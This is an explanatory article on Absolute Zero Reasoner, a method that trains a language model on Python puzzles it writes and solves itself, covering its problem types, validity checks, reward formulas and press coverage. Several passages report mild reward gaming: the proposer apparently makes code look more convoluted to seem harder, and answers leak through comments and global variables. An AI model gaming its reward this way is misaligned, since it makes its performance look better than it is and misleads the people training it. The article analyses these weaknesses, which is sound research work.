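# Absolute Zero Reasoner: a language model trained on problems it sets itself

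## What is Absolute Zero Reasoner, and who built it?

Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model on problems that the model writes itself. The model writes small puzzles in the programming language Python and tries to solve them. A separate program runs the code to check the answers, and training uses the results to make the model better at solving puzzles and at writing ones of a useful difficulty. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Pennsylvania State University published the method in May 2025. Their paper, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses that name for the general scheme, in which one model proposes tasks, solves them and learns from both while an outside environment checks the answers. AZR is the first system they built on this scheme.

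In a small puzzle, the model might write a function that sorts a list of numbers and drops the largest, and pick [4, 9, 2] as the input. Python runs the function and gets [2, 4]. The model then sees only the function and the input, and has to work out the result. In other puzzles, it sees the function and the result and has to find an input that produces it, or it sees a few inputs and their results and has to write the function.

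AZR starts with an existing model and changes the stage of training that follows the model's initial training on a large amount of human writing. The researchers applied it to small open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). Most were from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, and one was from Meta's Llama family.

### From imitation to practice

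A language model predicts how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers run it over a huge amount of text and code, and after each prediction they adjust its parameters to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently and has learned a good deal of mathematics and programming, but developers have not yet trained it specifically to solve problems correctly.

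The oldest way to teach a model to reason is imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect problems, each with a worked solution and a final answer, and train the model to reproduce the solution fragment by fragment, much as in pretraining. This works, but a human expert or a stronger model has to write out the reasoning. Copying from a stronger model is called distillation. Imitation also pulls the model toward the route used in the written solution, even where the model could have reached the answer another way.

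Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without worked solutions. The model gets a problem and writes its own chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer. A program then checks only the answer, either by comparing it with a stored correct one or, if the answer is code, by running it against tests. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes the text of rewarded attempts more probable and the text of failed attempts less probable.

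This has two limitations. It works only where a program can check the answer, which favors mathematics and code over, say, essay writing. It also requires problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, no attempt stands out and the model learns next to nothing from that problem. Somebody therefore has to find problems at about the right level, and keep finding harder ones as the model improves.

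For a while, developers tended to train models first by imitation, to give them the habit of reasoning at length, and then by reinforcement learning. The "zero setting" skips the imitation and applies RLVR straight to a base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach prominent in January 2025 when it released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek gave R1 itself a few thousand worked examples before the main reinforcement learning began, but trained a sibling model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without them. Villpress' *Do AI Models Learn Best by Self-Questioning?*, an article on a small technology site, describes R1's key innovation as no longer needing human-written examples of reasoning, though strictly that describes R1-Zero. R1-Zero showed that long chains of thought can develop through practice and automatic checking alone, and other groups soon built on the idea. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*,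 for instance, Hu and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the recipe along with its code, training data and model weights.

"Zero" in these names means zero worked solutions. People still supplied the problems, along with the correct answers or tests. The zero-setting systems that Zhao and colleagues later used for comparison had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 such examples, with Open-Reasoner-Zero at 57,000. Absolute Zero also removes the human-supplied problem set.

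| Training method | Where the problems come from | Where the reasoning comes from | What settles the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) | People collect them | People or a stronger model write it out | The collected solutions |
| RLVR in the zero setting | People collect them | The model's own attempts | Stored answers or tests that people supply |
| Absolute Zero | The model writes them | The model's own attempts | The environment; in AZR, Python runs the code |

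The last column matters as much as the first because a model that wrote both its own problems and its own answer key could come to reward its mistakes, with nothing to correct a wrong key. In AZR, the model writes the program and picks the input, but the answer comes from running the program.

The researchers who built Absolute Zero Reasoner gave two reasons for training it without human-written problems. First, good problems with reliable answers take expert effort to produce, and the researchers expect the supply to fall behind demand, as they think is already happening with text for pretraining. Second, if AI systems one day surpass people, they may learn little from problems that people write. Neither concern was pressing for models of the size the researchers trained. One of their comparison systems used only 2,000 coding problems, which would not be hard to collect. The case for Absolute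 Zero therefore rests mostly on later and larger models. The experiments on small models can test whether the method works, but they don't show that anyone needed it yet.

### Earlier systems that set their own tasks

The idea of a machine that sets its own training tasks is much older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist working in Switzerland, described a learner with two modules that agree on a computation to run and bet against each other on its outcome, so that each is rewarded for predicting what the other gets wrong. His 2011 PowerPlay framework repeatedly searches for the simplest problem that the current solver cannot yet solve, together with a change to the solver that lets it solve the problem without losing any older skills.

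The most famous successes came from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with no data from human games, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. At the end of that year, AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, starting from only the rules.

In a game like Go, self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically because the opponent is a copy of the player and improves at the same rate, and the rules determine who won. A system that writes puzzles could keep producing trivial or impossible ones, so it needs an incentive to aim in between. In 2018, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues worked on this problem using a method they called asymmetric self-play. One program, Alice, does something in a simulated world, and another, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice gets a larger reward when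 Bob takes a long time and Alice took a short time, which pushes Alice toward tasks just beyond Bob's ability.

AZR's reward for writing problems belongs to this family. The model both proposes and solves problems, and Zhao and colleagues reward it for proposing ones that it solves only some of the time. Self-play, agents that invent problems, and checking answers by running code all existed before AZR.

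The researchers present the combination of these ideas as a new way to train reasoning in language models. A single model proposes tasks based on how much it can learn from them, then solves them. An environment confirms that each task is valid and checks the answer, and no human-curated problems or answers are used anywhere in the loop. The claim of novelty seems fair. The pretrained model is probably the most consequential part. Alice could only move about in a small simulated world, and AlphaZero could only play the game it was given. A language model trained on a lot of code can write an enormous variety of programs from the first day, and each is a possible exercise. AZR therefore also starts much further along than AlphaZero, which began with random play, so "zero" refers to rather different starting points in the two names.

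### The paper

Eleven people wrote the paper: Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu, Yang Yue, Tong Wu, Quentin Xu, a second Yang Yue, Matthieu Lin, Shenzhi Wang, Qingyun Wu, Zilong Zheng and Gao Huang. Zheng, of BIGAI, and Huang, of Tsinghua, are the corresponding authors. The group posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2025, less than four months after DeepSeek-R1 came out. They also released the code, trained models and training logs so that other groups could rerun the method and look for weaknesses. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

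*Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data* kept its full title between the preprint and the conference version, but a phrase in the abstract changed. The preprint describes a model that learns "without relying on any external data", which became "without relying on any external human or distillation data" in the conference version.

The new wording is easier to defend because AZR does take in something from outside the model on every round. It receives the results that Python returns, and without them the method would have nothing to learn from. This stage of training used no problems or solutions collected from people and no outputs copied from a stronger model. Even the narrower phrase is true only of this stage, because the base models had already learned from human text and code. The edit was also incomplete, since the phrase "trained entirely without external data"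 remains further down in the same abstract. In a headline, "zero data" is best understood as zero curated problems and solutions after pretraining.

### The WIRED article and its spread

A general readership heard about AZR in January 2026, when the American magazine WIRED ran an article on it. A 9 January post on the technology forum Slashdot, *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*, reproduces a long passage from the article. WIRED compared the method to how people learn once they begin asking their own questions, described the loop of posing, solving and checking problems, and reported that the method had improved the coding and reasoning of Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

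WIRED described the results more cautiously than the authors did. It reported that the trained model had beaten "some" models that learned from human-curated data, while the authors claim in their abstract that AZR is state of the art overall. WIRED also reported the method's main restriction, which is that for now it works only on problems that are easy to check, such as mathematics and code. Extending it to tasks like browsing the web or doing office chores might require the model itself to judge whether an agent had acted correctly. Zheng, one of the researchers WIRED quoted, called the approach "kind of a way to reach superintelligence", if it could take models beyond what people can teach them.

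It is not clear why the article came out eight months after the paper. One guess is that NeurIPS, which had met in December, brought attention back to the work. Another is rising interest in models that teach themselves, which Axios' *AI could soon improve on its own* (2026), a newsletter of 27 January, describes as a fast-growing research focus for startups and leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind.

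Established newspapers and broadcasters in other countries do not seem to have taken up the WIRED article. The foreign coverage that exists draws on other sources. The Lebanese news site This is Beirut published an undated article, *When AI Learns Without Us*, that doesn't mention WIRED and sends readers to a video from the YouTube channel TheAIGRID. The gadget site Geeky Gadgets ran a similar undated piece, which describes a system that trains itself without human-generated data and blurs the line between human and machine intelligence.

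These accounts go well beyond what the paper reports. *This is Beirut* said that AZR "has no boundaries" and is not limited to a specific domain, and asked who remains in control. In the experiments, every problem AZR set itself was a short Python exercise of one of three types, which the authors had fixed in advance. They did raise a narrower safety concern, about occasional disturbing passages in one model's reasoning.

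Most comments under the Slashdot post were scornful. Several readers argued that a model trained on its own output must amplify its own errors. One commenter replied that the approach should work quite well if the system has a valid way to test its results, but will probably amplify garbage otherwise. AZR tests its results with the Python interpreter, which returns a program's true output regardless of what the model predicted.

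## How does the model write a problem and get a correct answer to check against?

Every AZR problem starts from a program p, an input i, and the output o that Python returns when it runs p on i, so o = p(i). *Absolute Zero* calls this set a triplet. The model, as proposer, writes the program and the input. The training system then hides one part of the triplet, and the same model, now as solver, has to recover it from the other two.

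Nobody has to write the answer, because a computer gets it by running the program. Running a short program takes a fraction of a second, while predicting its output by reasoning may take a page of steps. The proposer can therefore write a problem that it couldn't solve itself, and the answer is still correct if the proposer misunderstands its own program.

Take a function that adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list:

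```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

Given [1, 2, 3], the function skips the 2 and returns 1 + 9 = 10. The same function can be used for all three of AZR's problem types.

| Problem type | What the proposer writes | What Python adds | What the solver sees | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The function and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output, 10 | The function and [1, 2, 3] | The value 10 |
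| Abduction | The function and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output, 10 | The function and 10 | Any input for which the function returns 10 |
| Induction | Ten inputs and a short message, for a function already in store | Ten outputs | Five input-output pairs and the message | A function that gives the right outputs, including for the five hidden inputs |

### Deduction: find the output

In deduction, the solver traces the code as a programmer would on paper. It goes through the list, drops the 2, squares the 1 and the 3, adds the squares and answers 10. Python then compares its answer with the correct output by value rather than as text, so a set with its elements in a different order still counts as correct.

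The check covers only the final answer. In one example from the paper, a Llama model trained with AZR gets a function that returns True if a word begins with "code", and the input "cookie". The model's reasoning brings in a value, "codecandide", that appears nowhere in the program, and at one point concludes that the test succeeds. It then answers False, which is correct. With only two plausible outputs, a random guess would have earned the same reward half the time. The output is much harder to guess when a function returns a long list or a large number.

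### Abduction: find an input that works

In abduction, the solver sees the function and the output 10, and must find an input that produces it. The proposer wrote [1, 2, 3], but [3, 1] also gives 9 + 1 = 10, as do [1, 3, 8] and a list of ten 1s. The solver can't tell from the problem which one the proposer chose, so accepting only [1, 2, 3] would penalize correct reasoning. AZR instead runs the function on the solver's input and accepts the answer if the result matches the stored output.

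In one of the researchers' examples, a program searches the running totals of a list for two that differ by a target number. The solver had to find an input that makes the program return 1. It tried [1, 2] with a target of 1, traced the code, saw that this didn't work, and tried several more candidates before settling on [2, -1, 1] with the same target. The proposer had used a different input, but the solver got credit because the program returned 1.

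This freedom can make a problem much easier than it looks. In another of the paper's examples, the proposer describes an elaborate puzzle about turning a jumbled list into a matrix and back, in which the solver must recover the original list. But the program it writes uses only the length of the list, so any list of twenty elements produces the printed output. The solver still has to find the number twenty, which takes some effort, but it doesn't have to recover the original list.

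*A2RBench* (2026), a method for generating tests of abstract reasoning, is stricter and accepts only one-to-one functions, in which each output comes from exactly one input. It would therefore reject the sum of odd squares. The paper's reason is that code from a language model can run without an error and still contain badly flawed logic. AZR can tolerate more flawed logic because its deduction and abduction problems concern the program as written. The matrix function doesn't do what the model planned, but Python can still check its output for a list of twenty elements.

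### Induction: write the program

For induction, the system shows the proposer a program that has already passed the checks for deduction or abduction. The proposer writes ten new inputs and a message to help the solver. Python runs the program on each input, and the solver sees the first five input-output pairs and the message. For the sum of odd squares, the visible pairs might include [1, 2, 3] → 10, [2, 4] → 0 and [5] → 25, while [7, 2] → 49 stays hidden.

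The hidden pairs are there to stop the solver from memorizing the visible ones. Without them, it could pass with a program that returns 10 for [1, 2, 3], 0 for [2, 4], and so on for every visible pair. That program would fail on the hidden input [7, 2].

The message addresses another difficulty, that infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. From [1, 2, 3] → 10 alone, the rule might be to add the squares of the first and last numbers. The pair [5] → 25 rules this out if 5 counts as both first and last, since the answer would then be 50. More pairs narrow the choice but never reduce it to one function. A message such as "some of the numbers don't count" can point the solver toward the intended one.

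How much the message reveals varies a lot. One function in the paper replaces each number from 0 to 4 with another number and adds up the results. Its message contains only an invitation to work out the rule. The five visible pairs contain just enough information to do so, because a solver that guesses the replace-and-add pattern gets five equations, which determine all five replacement values. In another example, the message describes the whole procedure: sort the list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the products. This is close to an ordinary programming exercise, in which somebody describes a function and the model writes it. The researchers tell the proposer not to put the program itself in the message, but their validity check places no constraint on the message.

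They also leave the choice of inputs to the model. If the proposer picked ten lists of even numbers for the sum of odd squares, every output would be 0, and a function that always returns 0 would pass on both the visible and hidden pairs. *Reasoning Core* (2026), which designs problem generators for training language models, guards against this by selecting examples that rule out simpler programs, then using held-out cases to validate the one simplest program that remains. AZR instructs the model to choose inputs that cover the function's whole range of behavior, but none of its validity checks measures whether they do.

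### From one seed program to a growing store

The proposer works from examples of earlier problems, but at the start there are none. Zhao and colleagues therefore supplied a single triplet: the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, with "Hello World" as both input and output. They say the base model could start without it.

Before any training, the base model uses this seed to write a starting collection of 256 valid triplets, four times the batch size of 64. As the collection grows, each new request includes up to six triplets from it as examples. The system removes comments and global variables (values defined outside the function) from these starting programs. The same 256 triplets then fill two stores, called buffers, one for deduction and one for abduction. For the induction buffer, the base model writes inputs and messages for programs from the collection until it has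 another 256 valid problems. The model's parameters do not change during this phase.

After that, each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. For deduction and abduction, the system draws six past triplets at random from the matching buffer, shows them to the model and asks for a new program and input that differ from them. For induction, it draws one past program and asks for ten inputs and a message. It makes 64 requests of each type.
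2. Python runs the proposed programs, and the system discards those that fail the validity checks. The others go into the buffers.
3. The model tries to solve 64 problems of each type, using the new valid ones.
4. Python checks the answers, and the system updates the model on its results in both roles.

If the model produces fewer than 64 valid problems of some type, the system makes up the difference with random problems from that type's buffer. Short batches are likely when a model hasn't yet learned to format its proposals correctly. *reproducing absolute zero*, a post by Wingard on the forum LessWrong, describes a small replication in which a team of three rebuilt the loop in about five days, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a narrow family of problems about prime numbers. Whenever a proposal had the wrong format, their system substituted a problem the team had generated in advance,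 whereas AZR reuses problems the model wrote earlier. The model learned to format its proposals only around step 180 of 200. Its accuracy on a separate set of problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the run, but most of the practice behind that gain was probably on the substitutes.

A valid problem enters the buffer even if it earned the proposer no reward, so easy problems stay there and can be reused as examples or filler. This might hold the difficulty down. The researchers tried favoring recent problems as examples, but saw signs that training might collapse and went back to drawing evenly from the whole buffer. They also tried starting the buffer with problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, instead of the model's own. Coding scores were higher early on but leveled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

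The old, easy examples don't seem to have kept new problems easy. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, reran the original code and collected 800 deduction problems from different points in training. They had a trained 7-billion-parameter model and the base model it started from answer each problem eight times. Problems from later in training were harder and got longer answers. The original paper also reported that proposed programs became more complex and more varied over time.

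### What the validity checks catch and miss

Before a new deduction or abduction problem enters the buffer, it has to pass three tests.

Python runs the proposed program on the proposed input, and the system rejects the problem if the program raises an error or returns nothing. This check removes broken code but not trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. When the researchers tried asking the model to build new programs from earlier ones, it often wrote a valid function that only returned the earlier function's result, which made the problem no harder.

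**The program must avoid certain modules.** A module is a ready-made package of Python code. The researchers' list of 15 forbidden entries includes those for random numbers, dates and times, running other processes, and some operating system functions. Some of these could harm the computer, and others would make the output unpredictable. The list also includes hashlib and bcrypt, which scramble data, presumably because no solver could follow the scrambling by reasoning.

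This is a fairly weak safety measure. The researchers describe shutil, a module that can delete whole folders, as restricted, but their printed list omits it. The list also omits Python's built-in open function, which can overwrite a file without any module. The researchers tell the model not to read files or use the network, but the instruction can't block code that does either. For safer execution, they recommend running the code through an outside service such as E2B.

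**The program must give the same output twice.** A program that sometimes returns 10 and sometimes 12 has no single correct answer, so the researchers allow only deterministic programs, whose output depends on the input alone. Proving that a program is deterministic for every possible input would be impractical, so to save computing power, the system runs it twice on the proposed input and compares the results.

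A program whose output varies only occasionally will usually pass the two-run check. If it returns one value 99% of the time and a second value the other 1%, the two runs agree with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. Even a program that flips a fair coin would pass half the time. Banning the random module removes the most obvious source of variation, but others remain. For example, Python can order the words in a set differently each time it starts, so a program that turns such a set into a list may give the same result twice in a row and a different one after a restart.

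The system tests the program only on the proposer's input, which leaves a gap that matters mainly for abduction. The solver may answer with a different input, on which the program could behave unpredictably. This probably happens too rarely to do much damage, since occasional wrong rewards add some noise to training, while systematic errors could reinforce bad behavior.

For induction, the program has already passed the checks once. The system runs it on the ten new inputs and accepts the problem only if the program produces a valid output for every input.

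A problem can pass every test and still reveal its own answer. Suppose the proposer writes the line `example = [1, 2, 3]` above the sum-of-odd-squares function. In abduction, the solver sees the whole program and can copy the list as its answer. The researchers found that global variables sometimes leaked answers, particularly in abduction, and that comments sometimes explained what a function did.

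The researchers tried removing comments and global variables from the programs, and performance dropped each time. They suggest that comments act as hints from the proposer to the solver, making some otherwise impossible problems solvable. They also suggest that removing global variables kept the proposer from learning properly, because the system changed the proposer's programs after it had written them. A solver, they argue, may also learn something from reasoning toward an answer it can already see. The final version of AZR therefore leaves comments and global variables in all programs after the starting collection. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offer them as guesses, and a hint that helps training can still make a problem look harder than it is.

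None of the tests measures whether a problem is worth solving. *Reasoning Core* reports the same limit for its own basic checks, which confirm that a generator and its scoring program work together but not that a model can learn from the problems. AZR estimates a problem's worth through the proposer's reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeds.

### What the proposer's instructions ask for

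The researchers describe what a good problem looks like in a detailed prompt, which the model receives before it writes anything. Each of the three problem types has its own prompt, and those for deduction and abduction are nearly the same. In both, the researchers instruct the model to write a new Python program that takes "deep algorithmic reasoning" to solve, and explain that a "test subject" will receive the problem as an I.Q. test.

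The main function must be named f, take at least one input and return a value. It must finish within 10 seconds on a modern computer and must not print anything or depend on anything outside the program. It should also change its data several times, so that the solver has to keep track of many steps. The proposer may not use the forbidden words "in any form, even in comments". One of them is "time", so even a comment about the first time through a loop would break the rule as written.

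The researchers also suggest how to make a problem hard. They list data structures such as trees, stacks and graphs, and techniques such as recursion (a function that calls itself), dynamic programming (solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones) and backtracking (trying options and undoing those that fail). They tell the model to plan before writing the code. In one printed response, the proposer restates most of these requirements before it gets to any particular idea.

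The resulting problems look familiar. The paper's examples include finding the longest stretch of a list with at most a given number of different values, finding pairs of numbers with a given product, and computing a triangle's area from its sides. The first two are standard exercises in programming courses and job interviews. The model writes its own problems by following instructions that people wrote.

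The induction prompt asks for varied inputs and a message, and says the puzzle should be challenging "but not impossible". The deduction and abduction prompts ask for difficulty without that limit, so the reward has to discourage unsolvable problems of those two types. The emphasis on baffling a test subject may also have contributed to the alarming passage that one Llama model produced while writing a problem.

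The researchers appear to have swapped one line between the deduction and abduction prompts. The deduction prompt contains the abduction instruction, to make the input hard to predict from the output, and the abduction prompt contains the instruction to make the output hard to predict from the input. The mistake probably did little harm, because the proposer writes a program and an input in both cases.

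## How do rewards turn solved and failed problems into learning?

AZR rewards the model for both the problems it writes and the answers it gives, so what it learns in each role depends on how the researchers set the two rewards.

### One objective for two roles

*Absolute Zero* combines both roles in a single quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
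J(θ) = average over z and τ of [ r_propose(τ) + λ · average over y of r_solve(y) ]
```

θ stands for the model's parameters, and z for the material the proposer sees, which in AZR comes from the stores of earlier problems. The proposer writes a task τ, the environment turns it into a question with a known answer, and the solver gives its own answer y. The two r terms are the rewards for the problem and for the answer. λ, which can't be negative, sets how much solving counts relative to proposing.

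In the general scheme, r_propose represents how much the model would improve by training on the problem. Measuring this directly would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to be trained on each problem separately and then tested. AZR instead bases the reward on how often the solver currently succeeds at the problem, which takes much less computation to measure. *CompassPlay* (2026), a later self-play method, describes this kind of difficulty reward as common and replaces it with one based on how a problem changes the solver, which is closer to the original definition.

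### What a problem earns

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To set the proposer's reward, the system has the model try each valid problem eight times and calculates the share of successes, s. The learnability reward is then:

```
r_propose = 0        if s = 0 or s = 1
r_propose = 1 − s    otherwise
```

| Successes in eight tries | Success rate s | AZR's reward for the problem | Variance, s(1 − s) |
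|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver gets right only once in eight tries, and a little more than half as much to problems it gets right half the time. The researchers, however, write that problems of "moderate difficulty" earn the most.

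If the solver would get a problem right 5% of the time in the long run, it will fail all eight tries about 66% of the time, and the proposer will then get no reward. For a problem with a long-run success rate of s, the proposer's average reward is 1 − s − (1 − s)⁸. This is 0.29 at a success rate of 5% and 0.50 at 50%, and it peaks at 0.65 when the rate is about 26%. The reward therefore pushes the proposer toward problems that the solver gets right about one time in four, which are much easier than the rarely solved problems that the reward formula seems to favor.

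### Should the target be one in four or one in two?

Many researchers would aim for a success rate of one in two, because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The last column of the table shows this variance, which measures how much the result differs from one attempt to the next.

Variance matters if training compares each attempt at a question with the average result for that question. Suppose the solver's success rate is s. A correct answer then counts as 1 − s and a wrong one as −s, so the average size of the training signal is 2s(1 − s), which is twice the variance. That is 0.5 at an even chance, about 0.22 at one success in eight, and zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that under most existing methods a model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves,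 and that choosing questions with high variance allows a large expected improvement. In their experiments, this choice led to higher final test accuracy and could do so in a third of the training steps. However, they selected from existing question sets, while a reward also has to train a model to write the questions.

AZR gives the proposer an average reward of 0.65 for a problem that the solver gets right a quarter of the time, and 0.25 for one it gets right three quarters of the time. A reward based on the variance of the solver's results would be the same for both. AZR should therefore produce harder problems and more failed attempts than a variance-based reward would. This weakens the learning signal moderately, since the variance at a success rate of 26% is still about three quarters of its maximum.

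Experiments that compared the two targets disagree. *SPICE* (2025), a self-play method that works from a collection of documents, tested AZR's reward against three others. A reward based on variance, which peaks at an even chance of success, did best on every benchmark. But when Chae and colleagues changed AZR to use the reward 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which also peaks there, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They note that a later system, R-Zero, used this reward successfully, and conclude that R-Zero's gains probably came from other parts of its design. A 2% difference could easily be random variation, so the safest reading is that the exact peak matters little in AZR.

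Some later methods reward problems that the solver rarely solves. *ANCORA* (2026) considers the variance reward, but in its main run rewards the proposer only when exactly one of the solver's attempts succeeds. One reason is that its solver's training already gives rare successes extra weight. AZR's training doesn't, so the argument applies only partly to AZR. *GASP* (2026) uses two rewards, one that peaks at a success rate of 50% and another that peaks at 10%.

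All of these rewards rely on the solver's success rate, which doesn't show why it fails. If an answer is one of eight equally likely values and the solver guesses, the problem looks hard but solvable. A proposer can also make a program harder to follow without making its underlying idea deeper. The AZR researchers found some sign of this when they compared proposed programs with the solver's own programs for the same function. The proposed ones scored 0.27 points higher on average on a measure of how hard code is to read. The researchers suggest that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted.

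The researchers also tried rewarding complexity and variety directly, using standard measures of code complexity, the number of edits between a new program and the examples in the prompt, and the rarity of an input or output. They tested four ways of combining these bonuses with the main reward, by adding or multiplying, and found simple addition the most stable. None of the bonuses helped much, so the final version uses only the learnability reward and penalties for badly formed responses.

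### Penalties for badly formed responses

Every response has to follow a template from DeepSeek-R1, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A response that breaks the format gets a reward of −1. The researchers also count a proposed problem as badly formatted if it fails Python's validity checks, so broken code gets −1 too. A valid problem gets its learnability reward, which is never below 0.

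The paper gives two different values for the solver's reward when an answer is wrong but in the right format. The basic reward is 0, but the formula that adds the penalties gives −0.5, which is presumably the value used in training. With −0.5, a wrong answer scores only half a point more than an unreadable one, while a correct answer scores another 1.5 points. With 0, each step would have been one point, and training would have put more weight on format.

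The penalties matter most at the start, when a model may produce few valid problems. In Wingard's small replication, the proposer's average reward stayed negative until the model learned the format late in the run, and then rose only to around 0. A valid problem earns 0 if the solver always or never gets it right, so the proposer had apparently barely begun to learn which problems were useful.

### Six separate baselines

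A reward of 0.5 could be good or bad, depending on what similar responses earn. Training therefore compares each reward with a baseline, usually an average, to get an adjusted score called the advantage. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

AZR calculates advantages with a method the researchers call Task-Relative REINFORCE++. It sorts responses into six groups, one for each combination of problem type and role. Within a group, it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are:

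```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Suppose a group contained just four deduction problems. The solver got the first right in one of eight tries, the second in four and the third in none, and the fourth problem failed Python's checks. The average reward is about 0.094 and the standard deviation about 0.704.

| Proposed problem | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
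|---|---|---|---|
| Solved once in eight tries | 0.875 | 0.781 | 1.11 |
| Solved four times | 0.5 | 0.406 | 0.58 |
| Never solved | 0 | −0.094 | −0.13 |
| Invalid | −1 | −1.094 | −1.55 |

The unsolved problem is slightly discouraged, but only because the others earned fairly high rewards. In a real group of 64 proposals, suppose that 60 were invalid and the other four were valid but earned 0. Each of those four would have an advantage of about 3.9. Early in training, this strongly pushes the model toward writing valid problems of any difficulty. Once most proposals pass the checks, the advantages depend mainly on difficulty.

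The method adapts the algorithm from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which uses a single baseline for the whole batch. That suits one kind of task better than six. Suppose the example also included four solver responses, three correct ones with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −0.5. With one shared baseline, the advantage of the problem solved four times would fall from 0.58 to 0.19, while that of correct answers would rise from 0.58 to 0.88, because solving earns higher rewards on average than proposing. Separate baselines remove this difference. They also put both roles on the same scale, which may be why the researchers' list of settings has no value for λ.

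Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method from DeepSeek, goes further and gives every question its own baseline by sampling several answers and comparing them with one another. A correct answer to a hard question therefore gets a larger advantage than a correct answer to an easy one. In AZR, both get the same advantage if they share a baseline, and even a correct answer to a problem that the solver always gets right has a positive advantage. Over many attempts these updates cancel out, because the model can't make all its possible responses more probable at once, but in a single step they add noise.

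Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's small groups can produce enormous advantages, because the standard deviation it divides by is close to zero when the answers to a question earn nearly the same reward. They also argue that the model can overfit, because it learns to beat its other answers to the same question. They trained models on just 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and tested them on the 2025 one. GRPO scored 95% on the training problems and 0% on the new ones, while their method scored 71% and 2.5%. When they trained on a much larger set of mathematics problems, the two methods were within about two points of each other. Overfitting to a few questions is also less of a risk for AZR, because it keeps writing new ones.

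AZR's choice is also practical, because it trains on only one answer per problem and so has no other answers to the same problem for comparison. The eight tries used to estimate difficulty appear to be separate from the training answers, since the training batch has no room for them.

### Changing the model in small steps

The update itself follows Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method for keeping each change small. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in a response, PPO divides its probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the response. With A for the advantage and ε for a small number, each token contributes:

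```
min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )
```

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising a token's probability from 10% in a good response increases the objective only until the probability reaches 12%. In a bad response, lowering it from 10% increases the objective only until it reaches 8%. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so a correct final answer also reinforces any faulty reasoning before it.

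Clipping limits how much the model changes in one step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's behavior departs from the starting model's, and the standard form of REINFORCE++ includes one. The AZR researchers left it out, so nothing in the objective keeps the model's behavior close to the starting model's.

Chae and colleagues measured how many parameters had changed by the end of training. In the 7-billion-parameter coder model, about 46% were exactly unchanged. AZR changed a larger share than ordinary RLVR but a smaller share than supervised fine-tuning. This share doesn't account for the size of the changes, so it is only a rough measure of how much training changed the model.

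The AZR researchers included a bonus for keeping the model's word choices varied, with a weight of only 0.001. Chae and colleagues found that the variety still fell during training, as it tends to in other RLVR systems.

### What 500 steps add up to

The researchers used the same settings for every model. Training lasted 500 steps, with 64 responses in each of the six groups, or 384 per step. The learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, stayed at one millionth (1e-6). These settings imply roughly the following totals:

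| Responses | Per step | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed problems | 192 | 96,000 |
| Tries to estimate difficulty | Up to 1,536 | Up to 768,000 |
| Solver answers used for training | 192 | 96,000 |

The solver therefore makes at most 864,000 attempts, and fewer in practice because invalid proposals don't get eight tries. There are also fewer than 96,000 different problems, and at most 64,000 of the proposals contain a new program, since induction problems reuse old ones. Even so, the model may practice on more problems of its own than the 57,000 examples people collected for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

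Up to four fifths of all these responses serve only to set the proposer's reward. That much computation is hard to justify if training the proposer adds little. The researchers tested separately whether it helps.

The experiments ran on clusters of A800 GPUs, a version of Nvidia's A100 chip made for the Chinese market. The paper's list of settings doesn't include running times. Wingard says training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on four A800s. If that is right, training took about 240 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a university laboratory.

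### Partly opponents, partly partners

The researchers call the two roles "mildly adversarial" because when one earns more, the other often earns less. Whenever the solver succeeds at least once, its average basic reward and the proposer's reward add up to 1. If the solver gets a problem right twice in eight tries, it averages 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. At six successes, the figures are reversed.

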